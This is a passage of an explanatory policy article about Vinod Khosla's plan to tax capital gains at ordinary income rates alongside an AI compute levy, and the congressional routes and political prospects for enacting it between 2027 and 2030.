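But Khosla has committed himself to more than OpenAI has. He named a tax, a rate and a starting date, and the tax would apply to him. If he sold shares that had cost him almost nothing, he would need a price about 29 percent higher to keep as much after tax as he would today.

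Greater public acceptance of AI might raise the value of his shares by that much, particularly if the alternative was a strict law, or it might make no difference. He can reduce the risk by keeping his shares. Leicht's accusation is therefore less persuasive against Khosla than against OpenAI, but Khosla has a financial reason to offer voters a tax plan instead of limits on AI.

Khosla's motives matter more for the details he has left open, such as which shares count as an exempt small-company investment and what revenue the compute levy would cover. Legislators should not let AI investors decide those details. His motives don't affect how much the tax would raise or whom it would help.

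### How a tax bill becomes law

Congress can pass a tax change as an ordinary bill or through budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes and spending. Most ordinary bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The president can veto either kind, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

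| Route | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 60 votes to end debate, then a majority | Signs it or lets it become law |
| Reconciliation | Majority | Majority | Signs it or lets it become law |
| Overriding a veto | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Consent not needed |

The Byrd rule strictly limits what a reconciliation bill can include. *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* (Dorf, 2026) explains that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, can find a provision "extraneous" if its budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other purpose. The bill also may not increase deficits beyond the years it covers, usually ten. Keeping a provision that breaks these rules takes 60 votes, unless a majority is willing to override the parliamentarian.

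Most of Khosla's plan would fit in a budget reconciliation bill. Equal rates, the exemption, the refunds and the compute levy all change federal revenue, and payments to displaced workers are spending. Congress could probably fund free AI medical advice too, but a clause cancelling New York's restrictions on such advice would look like regulation. Rules on how a sovereign wealth fund votes its shares could raise a similar problem.

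The limit on deficits would be a much bigger obstacle to the March plan, because the Joint Committee on Taxation would probably expect equal rates to cover only a small fraction of the exemption's cost. Congress would have to find other revenue or let the exemption expire, as it planned to do with many of the 2017 tax cuts. A candidate who had promised a permanent exemption for people earning less than $100,000 might therefore deliver one that lasted only a few years.

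The June plan could fit the limit more easily if the law allowed payments only from money already collected, but displaced workers would then have no guaranteed benefit.

### The next two years

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats had won 253 of the 435 House seats by 5 November, with 27 races uncalled, according to *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need at least ten Republican votes even if they won all 27 races. They also lack a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

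Democrats still plan to use the majorities they have. Representative Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania is considering putting much of the party's economic agenda into one filibuster-proof bill, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Democrat Plans to Dare Trump to Veto Popular Bills* (2026). A veto would give Democrats something to campaign on in 2028. The Associated Press also expects them to pass tax changes that Trump may block (*Democrats eye big spending and tax rewrites*, 2026).

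Khosla's plan is not among House Democrats' announced priorities. Their leaders want to begin with health care, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Democrats also want to reverse parts of the Republicans' 2025 budget law, including work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

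Democrats have not agreed on how to pay for their agenda. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who is about to become the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, is open to raising money for it but wary of a firm rule that Democrats must do so. Rubin (2026) reported in *Democrats Torn Over Floating New Taxes to Cover Multitrillion-Dollar Agenda* that Schatz objects to Democrats having to pay for their plans when Republicans borrow for theirs. If his view prevailed, Democrats could pass a large tax cut without taxing capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income, which is the part of Khosla's plan that depends on his argument about AI and capital.

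Trump calls himself "Veto Corleone" but has signalled that he is willing to work with Democrats, according to *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power* (Reed, 2026). Dorf notes that Trump has offered to help cap credit card interest at 10 percent, and that he let a housing bill become law in 2026 without signing it. A tax exemption for workers might interest him, but a large increase in the tax on gains almost certainly would not, because his administration is working to reduce that tax.

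If the administration succeeded in indexing gains for inflation, equal rates would also raise less for a future president, unless Congress reversed the change.

### After the 2028 election

Khosla's schedule fits the political calendar. A president elected in November 2028 would take office in January 2029 and could try to pass a reconciliation bill that year. The new rates and the exemption could begin in January 2030, the date Khosla gave in March.

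The president's party would need majorities in both houses, or an even split in the Senate with the vice president breaking the tie. If that party was the Democrats, the bill would depend heavily on their moderates. Political Wire's *Democrats Eye Affordability Agenda Despite Vetoes* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats won Senate seats in conservative states such as South Carolina and Mississippi in November 2026, and that moderates say they helped deliver the majority. Senators elected that year normally serve until January 2033, so they would vote on any such bill in 2029.

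Democrats last had such an opportunity in 2021, when they controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. The House tax-writing committee cut President Biden's proposed top rate on capital gains from 39.6 to 25 percent, and Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona opposed raising rates at all. Democrats needed her vote because the Senate was evenly split, and the law that passed in 2022 left capital gains rates unchanged.

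Khosla's top tax rate on capital gains would be 37 percent before the 3.8 percent investment tax, slightly lower than Biden proposed, but his plan would raise taxes on many more investors. Unlike Biden's tax increase, it would also cut income taxes for most workers in moderate senators' states. That might win over a senator from Mississippi, where incomes are low and large capital gains are rare. The plan would be much less appealing if the official estimate showed that taxing capital gains at the same rates as wages could pay for only a small part of the cut.
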